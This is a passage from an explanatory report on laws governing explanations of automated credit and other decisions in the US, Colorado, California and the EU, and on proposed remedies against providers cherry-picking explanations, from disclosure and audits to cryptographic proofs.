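Auditors could also write explanations themselves. Barach's test needs only two queries per decision, few enough to run it on every rejection, and it identifies the features that made the difference. Auditors could give Alice both the explanation about income and work and the one about gender, so Bob would no longer control what she learns. But with hundreds of features, the auditors could not tell her everything either, and they would have to make many of the choices that providers make now. Barach, for example, chose to compare candidates with the advantaged group rather than the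 average candidate, because comparing them with an average could make the test report bias in a decision that had ignored sex, race and age.

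## What the law requires of those who must explain

Even if auditors find that a lender could have sent a refused applicant a more useful letter, a regulator can act only if the letter broke a rule. The main rules in the United States and the European Union are as follows.

| Law | Who must explain | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Lenders | Within 30 days of receiving a complete application | In force |
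| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Lenders that used a credit score | After refusing credit | In force |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Organizations whose software influences important decisions | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |
| Privacy regulations (California) | Larger businesses whose software replaces human decisions | Before use, and on request | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |
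| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Organizations that control personal data | When they collect data, and on request | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Organizations that use high-risk AI systems | On request | Due in August 2026, before EU bodies agreed to delay the Act |

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out what lenders must tell the people they refuse. A lender can either state its principal reasons in the refusal letter or tell the applicant she has a right to ask for them. An applicant who never asks may therefore get no explanation.

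Under Regulation B, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Our lender therefore cannot simply write that the applicant needed 10 points and got 7.

The CFPB's official interpretation adds stricter limits. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

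Many lenders combine software with human judgment, and their reasons for refusing an applicant must then come from the stage she failed. If she passes the software's test and an employee then refuses her, the lender must give the employee's reasons and cannot substitute a more presentable one from the software. If her score neither passes nor fails and an employee then refuses her, the lender must give reasons from both stages.

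Lenders still have a lot of choice because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, neither the statute nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. The official interpretation, which dates from 1985, accepts either of the two calculations that gave our applicant different principal reasons. Barocas and colleagues are not sure that lenders use either one.

The calculations also work only if each factor has its own points, as in the loan formula. With a complex model, a lender must choose a method such as SHAP to divide the score among the features before it can compare anyone's points with an average. The interpretation contains no guidance on that choice.

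### Reasons for a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs credit reports and the scores that companies calculate from them. A lender that uses such a score in refusing an applicant must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

The key factors listed with a credit score explain the score rather than the refusal. Suppose an applicant's score is low because she uses most of her credit limit, but the lender refuses her mainly because she has just changed jobs. Under the CFPB's interpretation of the ECOA, listing the key factors is not enough, and the lender must also tell her that the job change was a reason for the refusal.

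The applicant may therefore receive two lists of reasons that describe two different models. The lender chooses how to select the reasons on one list. The company that calculates credit scores usually supplies the other, so it has a similar choice, although the applicant may never have dealt with that company.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to modern models. One, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), took the position that using complex algorithms for credit decisions does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons.

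In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) concluded that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in its own sample notices if those reasons do not specifically and accurately describe the principal reasons for their decision. Lenders also may not give reasons so broad that they obscure the real ones. Earnest allegedly had this kind of problem because its employees chose reasons from a menu that lacked some of the factors in the company's models.

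The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

Withdrawing the circulars did not change Regulation B, because they explained the regulation without amending it. The requirement that reasons be accurate is in the official interpretation, which predates the circulars. But a lender that ticks the closest reason on the checklist may now find it easier to argue that it was following the government's form.

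### Colorado

In May 2026, Colorado replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect with a narrower one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

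The duty to explain applies only if the software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Such influence is hard to establish when an employee looks at a score and then decides. An October 2026 draft of the implementing rules presumes influence if the employee reviewed the output and made a decision consistent with it. The organization can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the employee independently reviewed substantial information.

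Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. An experienced loan officer who would have refused the applicant anyway triggers it just by agreeing with the software. The objection is fair, but without some presumption, a lender could try to avoid explaining its decisions by having an employee glance at every score.

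After an adverse outcome, the organization must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out which software it used and what types of personal data went into it. She can ask the organization to correct factual errors and, "to the extent commercially reasonable," to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the software's output, but the statute does not expressly give the person the same access.

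The rules may close this gap. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require organizations to give the principal reasons "with specificity," but it accepts a statement that the decision was based on the applicant's credit score and length of employment. Like the federal rules, the draft would let our lender name length of employment without saying whether one year was too short or too long.

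On other points, the draft goes further than Regulation B. If a principal reason is a score or an inference about someone, the organization must identify it and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a larger deposit because software put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to tell her the score and explain that it came from her rental history and credit score.

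Fisher Phillips' article *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that an organization would break the proposed rules if it could not explain the principal reasons for a decision. An employer could not excuse itself by saying that its software supplier had no reasons to give. The CFPB had stated the same principle for credit decisions and then withdrawn it, and Colorado would apply it to many kinds of decisions.

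Colorado's law also covers some people who get what they applied for, but on worse terms. The borrower who pays 14 percent interest because nobody told her about the 7 percent loan probably still has no right to an explanation of her rate. The law compares her terms with those of "similarly situated" consumers, and the lender could argue that people who scored 13 points are not in the same situation as someone who scored 10. The worse terms must also be likely to limit or delay her access to credit.

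Lenders can use a federal credit notice to comply only if it meets Colorado's requirements, so they would have to add a description of the software's role. An organization may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is withholding something. The attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, and the details of the August draft may change. Crenshaw reports that the office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so a carelessly chosen explanation is unlikely to be a priority.

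### California

California's regulations on automated decisions are due to take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

California's rules apply to fewer organizations. A business must be large enough, or handle enough personal information, to fall under the state's privacy law, and its software must "substantially replace" human decisions. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the software's output analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the duty to explain by having such a person review its decisions.

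When the rules apply, the business must tell people what kinds of information affect the software's output before using it. People can later ask how the software processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. With some exceptions, the business must also let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human.

For the loan formula, the parameters could mean the weights 2, 3 and −1. An applicant who knew these weights and the passing mark could work out every change that would have got her the loan. For a model with thousands of parameters, the business would have to write a summary and decide what to put in it.

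### Who must explain in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "controllers", the organizations that decide why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

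Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people about automated decisions when obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for information later. All three articles use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR creates such a right.

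Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have settled much of that argument. The 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling concerned who must explain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a woman, and another company then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but treated the details of how it weighted her data as a trade secret.

The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when another party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Without this ruling, the agency could have said that it had made no decision, and the lender could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

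### What counts as meaningful information

The second ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information suggesting that her credit was very good, and explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

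An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. Another Austrian court then asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check the answer, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

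The Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", and held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough.

The explanation must let the person understand which of her personal data the controller used. The court added that it could be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017 partly as a way to meet the GDPR's requirements. The court did not say which changes the company should describe, or how to choose among them.

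The court was firmer about the mismatch between the good score CK had seen and the refusal. If the company had used a different profile to assess her, she was entitled to see it and to have the difference explained. A controller therefore cannot explain a decision by describing a tidier method than the one it used.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The ruling rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. In Colorado, by contrast, the organization itself makes the first decision about what to withhold.

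### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organization using the system must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. Article 86 applies only if other EU law does not already provide this right. It matters most when a human decides with the help of AI, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

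The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 is as open to interpretation as "principal reasons", so the article may require explanations for more decisions without much further limiting which explanation is chosen.

The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But in May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay implementation of the Act, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). People may therefore be unable to use this right from the original date.

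### The loan example under two laws

Suppose our lender's software makes the decision by itself, and the applicant asks for an explanation. The table shows how Regulation B and the GDPR would probably treat several possible answers. No court has ruled on these exact answers.

| What the lender writes | Regulation B | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our minimum score." | No | No |
| "Length of employment." | Yes, if the lender compares her with all applicants | Probably not, because it omits two of the three facts used |
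| "Income." | Yes, if the lender compares her with people who just passed | Probably not, for the same reason |
| "Debt." | No, since neither comparison puts debt first | Probably not |
| "If you had earned $45,000, we would have approved your loan." | Probably, if income is a principal reason under the lender's method | Possibly |
| The formula and her three figures, with no comment | Probably not, because it does not identify the principal reasons | Possibly, because this formula is simple |
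| "We used your income, time in the job and debt. Another $15,000 of income or another year in the job would have been enough." | Probably, if the lender treats both as principal reasons | Probably |

Under Regulation B, a lender may give either "Length of employment" or "Income" as its reason, although the two could lead the applicant to take different steps. A lender that names only the largest shortfall has a respectable defense, because the regulation sets no minimum number of reasons and does not define a principal reason by whether changing it would reverse the decision. The opposing argument is that the lender may not omit a principal reason, and that both reasons are principal because improving either would have been enough.

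The GDPR gives her a better chance of learning that all three features counted, but it is less clear what the lender must tell her about their effect. The lender might tell her about the $15,000 and leave out the extra year. A court could read the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling as requiring the lender to describe the effect of changing each fact it used, in which case the lender could not leave out the year. Or the court could decide that one informative change is enough, which would let the lender choose which one to give her.

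The first reading would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to be concise if the model used more facts. A lender that used 300 facts could not explain in a short letter what effect changing each one would have.

### Whether accuracy is enough

An organization may still be able to mislead people under these laws, even though it must give its actual reasons and cannot omit a principal one.

This argument is strong in the case of the 65-year-old whose age counted most against them. In the United States, a bank whose letter truthfully mentioned only their debt would still violate Regulation B. The bank could not excuse the omission by saying that applicants cannot change their age, because the notice must give the actual reasons whether or not people can act on them.

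The ECOA also bars credit scoring systems from counting age against applicants who are 62 or older, so an accurate notice would reveal that the bank had broken the law. If the bank removed age from the list of features its explanation software may cite, it would hide that violation and commit a second one.

US credit law forbids false reasons, such as those the CFPB found Citibank employees had invented to hide discrimination. It also forbids some true but selective explanations, including those that leave out a clearly decisive factor.

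The protection is weaker when several factors could reasonably be called the main one. The applicant whose file has the wrong start date is an example. Her lender compares her with people who barely passed and gives income as its only reason.

The lender used an approved method and reported the result accurately, but the letter gives her no reason to check the date. The letter would have mentioned length of employment if the lender had compared her with all applicants or given two reasons instead of one.

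Congress required lenders to give reasons partly so that applicants could correct mistakes in the information lenders relied on. This letter meets the requirement but doesn't enable the applicant to correct such mistakes.

A loan applicant whose lender has the wrong start date for her job would have a better chance of finding the error under the GDPR. An explanation that listed the data the lender had used would mention length of employment, and she could ask for a copy of the data and find the wrong date. A duty to disclose what went into the decision is more useful to her than a duty to state the main reason accurately, though it would help less if her start date were one of 300 entries.

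Regulation B's rules on selecting reasons also do not depend on why a lender prefers one method to another. Suppose one lender tests both comparisons and keeps the one that leads to fewer disputes, while another chose the same comparison years ago without much thought. If their letters are the same, both satisfy the rules on reasons.

Colorado's August draft might apply to the first lender. It requires notices to be accurate and also forbids writing or presenting them in a way that is "unfair, deceptive, false, or misleading". A regulator could argue that a true reason is misleading if the lender chose it to discourage questions, but the lender could reply that the draft accepts a short list of factors as specific enough. The regulator would also need evidence of how the lender chose the reason. Organizations must keep records showing they complied with the law, but the statute's examples,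 such as version numbers and change logs, do not include explanations the organization considered and rejected.

Accuracy rules also depend on someone being able to enforce them. CK could tell that something was wrong because the good score Dun & Bradstreet reported did not fit the refusal. Even so, more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favor and the Court of Justice's ruling on what the company had to tell her, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

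## Proposed remedies and their costs

A lender that follows every rule about giving accurate reasons can still choose which accurate reasons to give. Proposals to address that choice range from adding a sentence to the letter to banning complex models. Each would weaken at least one of the five premises, and each has a drawback.

### Disclosing the method

Barocas and colleagues think that decision makers should, "at an absolute minimum", disclose how they generate their explanations. They want lawmakers to amend the rules on adverse action notices to require this. It would weaken premise 4, that recipients cannot see the alternatives. A notice might say:

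*"Principal reason: length of employment. We compared your income, length of employment and debt with the averages for all applicants, and chose the factor on which you scored furthest below average."*

The applicant now knows that three features count, and that the reason depends on a comparison group.

A published method also makes it harder to treat similar people differently. With a single fixed method, the lender that told a man it favored to wait a year would have had to give the same advice to the older woman with the same three figures. As a short-term measure, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to make providers disclose the method and its settings, because providers would then find it harder to keep changing them.

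Few applicants could do much with the information, though. Someone who learns that the lender compared her with all applicants doesn't know what another comparison would have shown, because she doesn't have the averages. An adviser could ask for them, but the lender would still have picked the method. Goethals and colleagues accept that disclosure would leave some room for manipulation.

### Fiduciary duties

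A fiduciary must by law act in another person's best interests, as a lawyer must for a client. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring such a duty for organizations that explain their decisions. People may be unable to plan sensibly from any explanation of a complex model and so have to rely on the organization's advice, which it may give for its own reasons. The duty is aimed at premise 5, that the provider's interests may differ from the recipient's. In the example with two interest rates, the lender would have to mention the 7 percent loan even though this could cost it $700 a year in interest.

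The idea builds on a proposal for online companies by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who developed the concept of an "information fiduciary" to protect digital privacy (Balkin, 2015). Haupt (2020), in *Platforms as Trustees*, quotes the definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that, because of a relationship, "has taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain". According to barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020), which summarizes a later Balkin essay, these duties exist because people depend on digital businesses and are vulnerable to them. A refused applicant who needs a loan is in a similar position.

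In *Symposium*, Khan and Pozen give three reasons why Facebook, Balkin's main example, is unlike a doctor or lawyer. Some of these reasons apply to lenders better than others do.

- Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. A lender that gives up $700 has the same problem.
- Doctors and lawyers use professional judgment on a client's behalf and need private information to do it. Facebook provides a communications network, which doesn't require tracking people. Here a lender is closer to the lawyer, since it needs financial data to assess a loan and knows far more than the applicant about what would get her approved.
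- Clients understand the basic terms of the relationship, but surveys suggest that over two thirds of Facebook's users don't know it collects data to classify their interests. Loan applicants know they are asking for a loan, but probably not that the lender can choose among explanations.

A reasonable reply to the point about shareholders is that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable, so a legal duty to applicants would limit the pursuit of profit in the same way that safety rules do.

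A harder problem is that a loyal lender would sometimes have to advise people to act against it. The best advice for the 65-year-old might be to sue the bank. A lawyer with that conflict of interest would have to refer the client to someone else. A lender could perhaps do the same, but then the useful advice would come from the outsider.

Lawmakers could also write parts of the information fiduciary idea into statute. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* notes that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and argues that the concept is more valuable as a framework for legislation. A statute could require lenders to tell applicants about any cheaper loan they could get, without making lenders fiduciaries in general. According to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), federal and state privacy bills already reflected the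 model.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) also fear that the model encourages "an enervating complacency" about the structural power of platforms. In lending, a duty to explain loyally might similarly distract from whether the lender's criteria are fair.

### Studying what recipients do

Barocas and colleagues also call for research on what people do after receiving an explanation and which disclosures help them most. Such research bears on premise 3, that a recipient's options depend on the explanation she gets. If researchers found a type of letter that led people with errors in their files to check those files, and helped everyone else form a workable plan, the choice among explanations would matter less.

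A lender could tell an applicant what had worked for others in her situation, such as staying in the same job and getting a small raise. This advice wouldn't assume that one feature changes while everything else stays the same, because it would be based on people whose incomes, jobs and debts had changed together. The evidence could come from records of people who were refused and later approved, or from the people themselves. Barocas and colleagues point to Malte Ziewitz and Ranjit Singh, who have studied people's everyday strategies for dealing with models and explanations.

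Records of success can mislead, however. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants try to get a raise and 50 of them later get a loan, while 100 try to pay off their debts and 40 of them later get a loan. The records of approved applicants would contain more raises than repaid debts, although seeking a raise worked for 5 percent of those who tried it and paying off debt worked for 40 percent. To calculate these rates, researchers would have to follow everyone, including people who gave up or went to another lender, and a lender usually doesn't know what happened to those people.

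The findings could also be misused. A lender that learns which letters help people succeed will learn which ones make them give up, so it matters who runs the studies and whether the results are public.

### Giving several explanations

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people a diverse set of counterfactuals. Our applicant might learn that she could have qualified by earning $15,000 more, by spending another year in her job, or by clearing her debt and earning $5,000 more. This weakens premise 4, since she sees some of the alternatives. It also weakens premise 2, that explanations depend on the provider's choices, because the lender no longer has to guess which change would be easiest for her.

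An interactive tool goes further by letting people enter changes and see the result. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale proposed in 2014 letting consumers try out "hypothetical alterations" to their credit histories, and by 2020 Credit Karma offered a credit score simulator. Barocas and colleagues suggest adding a diverse set of explanations to such a tool as starting points, so that people don't stop exploring after a few small adjustments.

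The lender still decides which explanations go on the list. If it offers ten and none mentions age, the 65-year-old may be even more confident that age didn't count than after receiving only one. A tool that lets people change every feature the model uses would prevent this, but it would also reveal a great deal about the model.

### Useful explanations and secret models

Suppose the lender's tool answers only "approved" or "refused", and our applicant knows that the model is a weighted sum of three features. She keeps her job history and debt fixed and tries different incomes between zero and $102,400, halving the remaining range each time. After ten tries she knows, to within $100, that she needs $45,000. She repeats the search and finds that she needs $30,000 with two years in the job, and $35,000 with one year in the job and no debt.

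After 30 tries she can calculate that a year in the job is worth $15,000 of income, and that each dollar of debt cancels out 50 cents of income. From these two figures and any one of the three incomes, she can work out exactly whom the lender approves. She could have learned the same thing from three counterfactual explanations.

A larger model is harder to reconstruct. With 300 features, a linear model would take about 300 explanations or 3,000 tries, and a model with a curved boundary would usually take more. An applicant who receives three explanations therefore learns very little about a large model. Wachter and colleagues expect reasonable limits on the number of counterfactuals to help protect trade secrets and prevent gaming.

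But a limit per person doesn't stop people from pooling their letters. A competitor that collected three explanations each from 100 applicants would have 300 points on the boundary. A limit also means that someone must decide which three explanations each applicant gets, which brings back the power that the longer list was supposed to reduce. Giving more explanations makes the lender's choice among them matter less, but it also reveals more of the lender's model.

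How serious this concern is depends on what secrecy protects. If applicants learn that debt counts and pay it off, they become better borrowers and the lender loses nothing. If they learn that length of employment counts, and it is only a sign of reliability, some unreliable applicants will qualify by waiting. Secrecy from competitors mainly benefits the lender, and European courts already weigh that interest against the applicant's. A law would probably have to require firms to let people explore freely.

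### Treating explanations as promises

A person who follows a lender's advice may find that the model has changed in the meantime. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should therefore treat a counterfactual as a promise. Wachter and colleagues actually make a milder suggestion, that organizations "could contractually agree" to provide the outcome a person wants if she meets the stated terms within a set period.

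A promise weakens premise 2 by making the lender responsible for one of its assumptions, that the model will stay the same. If the lender promises our applicant a loan once she earns $45,000 and then raises its passing mark to 11, it still has to lend to her. The promise also gives the lender a reason to state its other assumptions. If a new job would reset her length of employment and leave her at 7 points, the lender will want to say so in the letter, because otherwise it may have to make a loan it would have refused.

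Keeping such promises can be expensive. Suppose 1,000 people meet the terms and borrow $10,000 each, but a recession raises the share who default from 5 to 10 percent. If the lender recovers nothing from the extra 50 defaulters, it loses another $500,000. To protect itself, it might require an income of $50,000 instead of $45,000, set a shorter deadline or charge everyone more. A deadline is a sensible compromise if people have enough time to meet the letter's terms.

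Guaranteeing the result does not control which explanation the lender picks. Bob's advice to Alice was good in the sense that she followed it and got her loan. If he had guaranteed the result, she would have had even less reason to wonder what he had left out.

### Public standards and independent audits

Goethals and colleagues argue that providers should not be the only ones to create and choose explanations where interests clash. They want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, and they want the people affected to have a say. Many explanations of a refusal would still be valid (premise 1), but the law would require a particular one. The provider would have fewer of the choices described in premise 2.

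A standard for loans might require lenders to name every feature that could have reversed the decision if it alone had been different. Our applicant would then read about both income and length of employment, so she would have a reason to check whether her file had the right start date. Hinns and colleagues propose that standards in fields such as banking also cover the types of model, the explanation methods, the changes that explanations may suggest and the criterion for ranking them.

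No standard will suit everyone. A rule that covers only single-feature changes would produce an empty list for an applicant who can qualify only by changing two features together. Goethals and colleagues doubt that any one method is best in all situations and expect agreement to take time. Lenders can send lawyers and statisticians to a consultation, while refused applicants rarely can, so a standard may reflect lenders' preferences.

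Even so, a public body has to choose before it knows who the applicants will be, and people can read its proposal and object, while a lender that chooses for itself has neither constraint.

Goethals and colleagues would also make independent audits mandatory, as in other industries. The prospect of a penalty gives a provider a reason to behave well even if its interests differ from the recipient's, which weakens premise 5. Standards would help auditors, who have trouble detecting a selective explanation when they must rely on the provider's own account of its criterion. Someone would have to pay for the audits. Wachter and colleagues call the cost of giving outsiders access to models "an important political issue" and leave it open.

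### Fixing the procedure in advance

Since cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the opportunity for it beforehand. One of their examples shows how much difference the timing can make. Bob's model refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. Two of the explanations available to him are:

- She would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man.
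- She would have got it if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent contract and been a year older.

The explanation about gender changes two features and the one about the contract changes three, so Bob would choose the explanation about gender if he prefers fewer changes. If he prefers the shortest straight-line distance, with the features on a common scale, he would choose the explanation about the contract, whose distance is 1.025 rather than 1.044. Both criteria are reasonable, so if Bob can see the explanations before he announces his criterion, he can pick distance and claim to have followed his own rule. Having to record the criterion first would stop him from switching when it selects the explanation about gender.

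This weakens premise 2 by reducing the choices a provider can make about an individual case. Hinns and colleagues want the record to include all the settings, the random seeds and the amount of computing allowed. The computing limit should be a number of steps, because a search that stops after ten seconds may find different explanations on a faster computer. A rule should also either determine the seeds or require the provider to combine the results from several seeds.

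A company can also search among equally accurate models for one that gives the result it wants, as Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Multiplicity*. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found no requirement to commit to an analysis plan in advance. They recommend such commitments for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. For models in everyday use, which change too often for this, they recommend that companies keep dated versions and settle disputes with the version that made the decision.

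Lenders could likewise register each version of their explanation software before it takes effect. A lender could get around this rule by testing 50 procedures on last year's applicants and registering the one that mentions age least often, and the record would look proper. But registration would still stop the lender from choosing a different procedure for each new applicant, and an outsider could read the registered version and ask why age was missing.

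A fixed procedure can also conflict with a fiduciary duty. If the lender has committed to reporting the smallest total change, it can't switch to better advice for a single parent who can't work longer hours. It could avoid this by registering a procedure that asks applicants about their limits first.

### Simpler models

Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a black box, a model too complex for people to follow, has discretion that neither explanation software nor regulation can completely remove. If a society won't allow any such discretion, the only solution they see is to forbid black boxes and use models that are interpretable or otherwise constrained. Goethals and colleagues also want more attention to interpretable models where the stakes are high.

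If the model is as simple as the loan formula, the lender can print it in the letter and applicants can find the alternatives for themselves, which weakens premises 2 and 4. A simple model also weakens premise 1, because it removes the disagreements that come from complexity, though not those over comparison groups and exchange rates. Most of these benefits depend on the lender publishing the model. If the lender keeps it secret, applicants get the same short letter as before, even if the model is interpretable.

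Simpler models may be less accurate. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues' complex model predicted 76 percent of test cases correctly, compared with 74 percent for logistic regression. That is a small difference on a small dataset, and it could be larger elsewhere. Bordt and colleagues warn that a ban could hold back innovation, including in health care.

They expected simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict. A lender could probably still manipulate one, for example by replacing age with the number of years since someone opened a first bank account and publishing a formula that looks harmless.

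### Explanations from a third party

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving individuals or trusted auditors access to "auditing APIs", which would let outside software request counterfactuals and perhaps calculate them. A consumer organization could then use the lender's model and the applicant's file to explain a refusal. This would weaken premise 5, because the organization has no stake in the loan. It would also weaken premises 2 and 4, because the organization, rather than the provider, would make the choices and could show the applicant several alternatives.

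The applicant could tell the organization that she needs to change jobs for better health insurance, and the organization could consider this without telling the lender. That would ease the autonomy paradox, in which a lender must pry into people's lives to give them good advice. It would also help with secrecy, since a lender can enforce a confidentiality agreement more easily against a few organizations than against thousands of applicants.

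For this to work, the lender has to keep a copy of the model that made each decision. Otherwise the lender may explain a newer model that would have treated the applicant differently.

The drawback is that the power to choose the explanation passes to the organization. If lenders pay for the service, it may avoid explanations that lead to complaints, and if advertisers pay, it may prefer explanations that sell courses. Public funding would avoid both problems. Applicants could also be free to ask a second organization and compare the explanations, which they can't do when only the lender explains.

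### Cryptographic proof

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets a lender prove how it produced an explanation without revealing its model.

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later claim that it came from different ones. The settings of the explanation method are either public or part of a commitment too.
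2. An applicant submits her details and receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data showing that the lender ran the stated method correctly on the committed model.
3. Her software checks the proof against the commitment. A false proof has only a negligible chance of passing.

The system also keeps the lender from exploiting the randomness in LIME's altered copies of the person. The lender commits to one random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and their sum determines the copies. Neither side controls the result, so the lender can't rerun the software until it gets an explanation it likes. This weakens premise 2 by removing some of the provider's choices.

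Proofs of this kind are slow to produce. Yadav and colleagues save time by proving that LIME's answer is the best fit, which takes less work than finding it again. In tests with small neural networks and standard LIME, the lender needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof and the applicant 0.12 seconds to check it. At that rate, about 43 servers running year-round could produce proofs for the 15.1 million US credit card applications that lenders refuse annually. Larger models would take longer.

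A valid proof shows that the lender followed its stated method, but not that the method was a good choice. A lender could commit to settings that it knows will keep age out of most explanations, and every proof would still pass. The proof would also pass for the applicant whose file has the wrong start date, because the lender did apply its model to that date. Cryptography is therefore most useful when combined with a public standard that would set the method the lender has to prove it followed.

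### What each remedy leaves untouched

In the table, "weakened" means that a remedy makes a premise less true without necessarily making it false. For example, showing people more explanations weakens the premise about hidden alternatives.

| Remedy | 1. Many explanations are valid | 2. Explanations are partial and rest on the provider's choices | 3. Options depend on the explanation | 4. Recipients can't see the alternatives | 5. Interests may differ |
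|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the method | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched |
| Fiduciary duties | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Weakened |
| Studying what recipients do | Untouched | Weakened | Weakened | Untouched | Untouched |
| Several explanations or an interactive tool | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched |
| Binding promises | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
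| Public standards | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Independent audits | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Weakened |
| Fixing the procedure in advance | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Simple, published models | Weakened | Weakened | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched |
| Third-party explanations | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Weakened | Weakened |
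| Cryptographic proof | Untouched | Weakened | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
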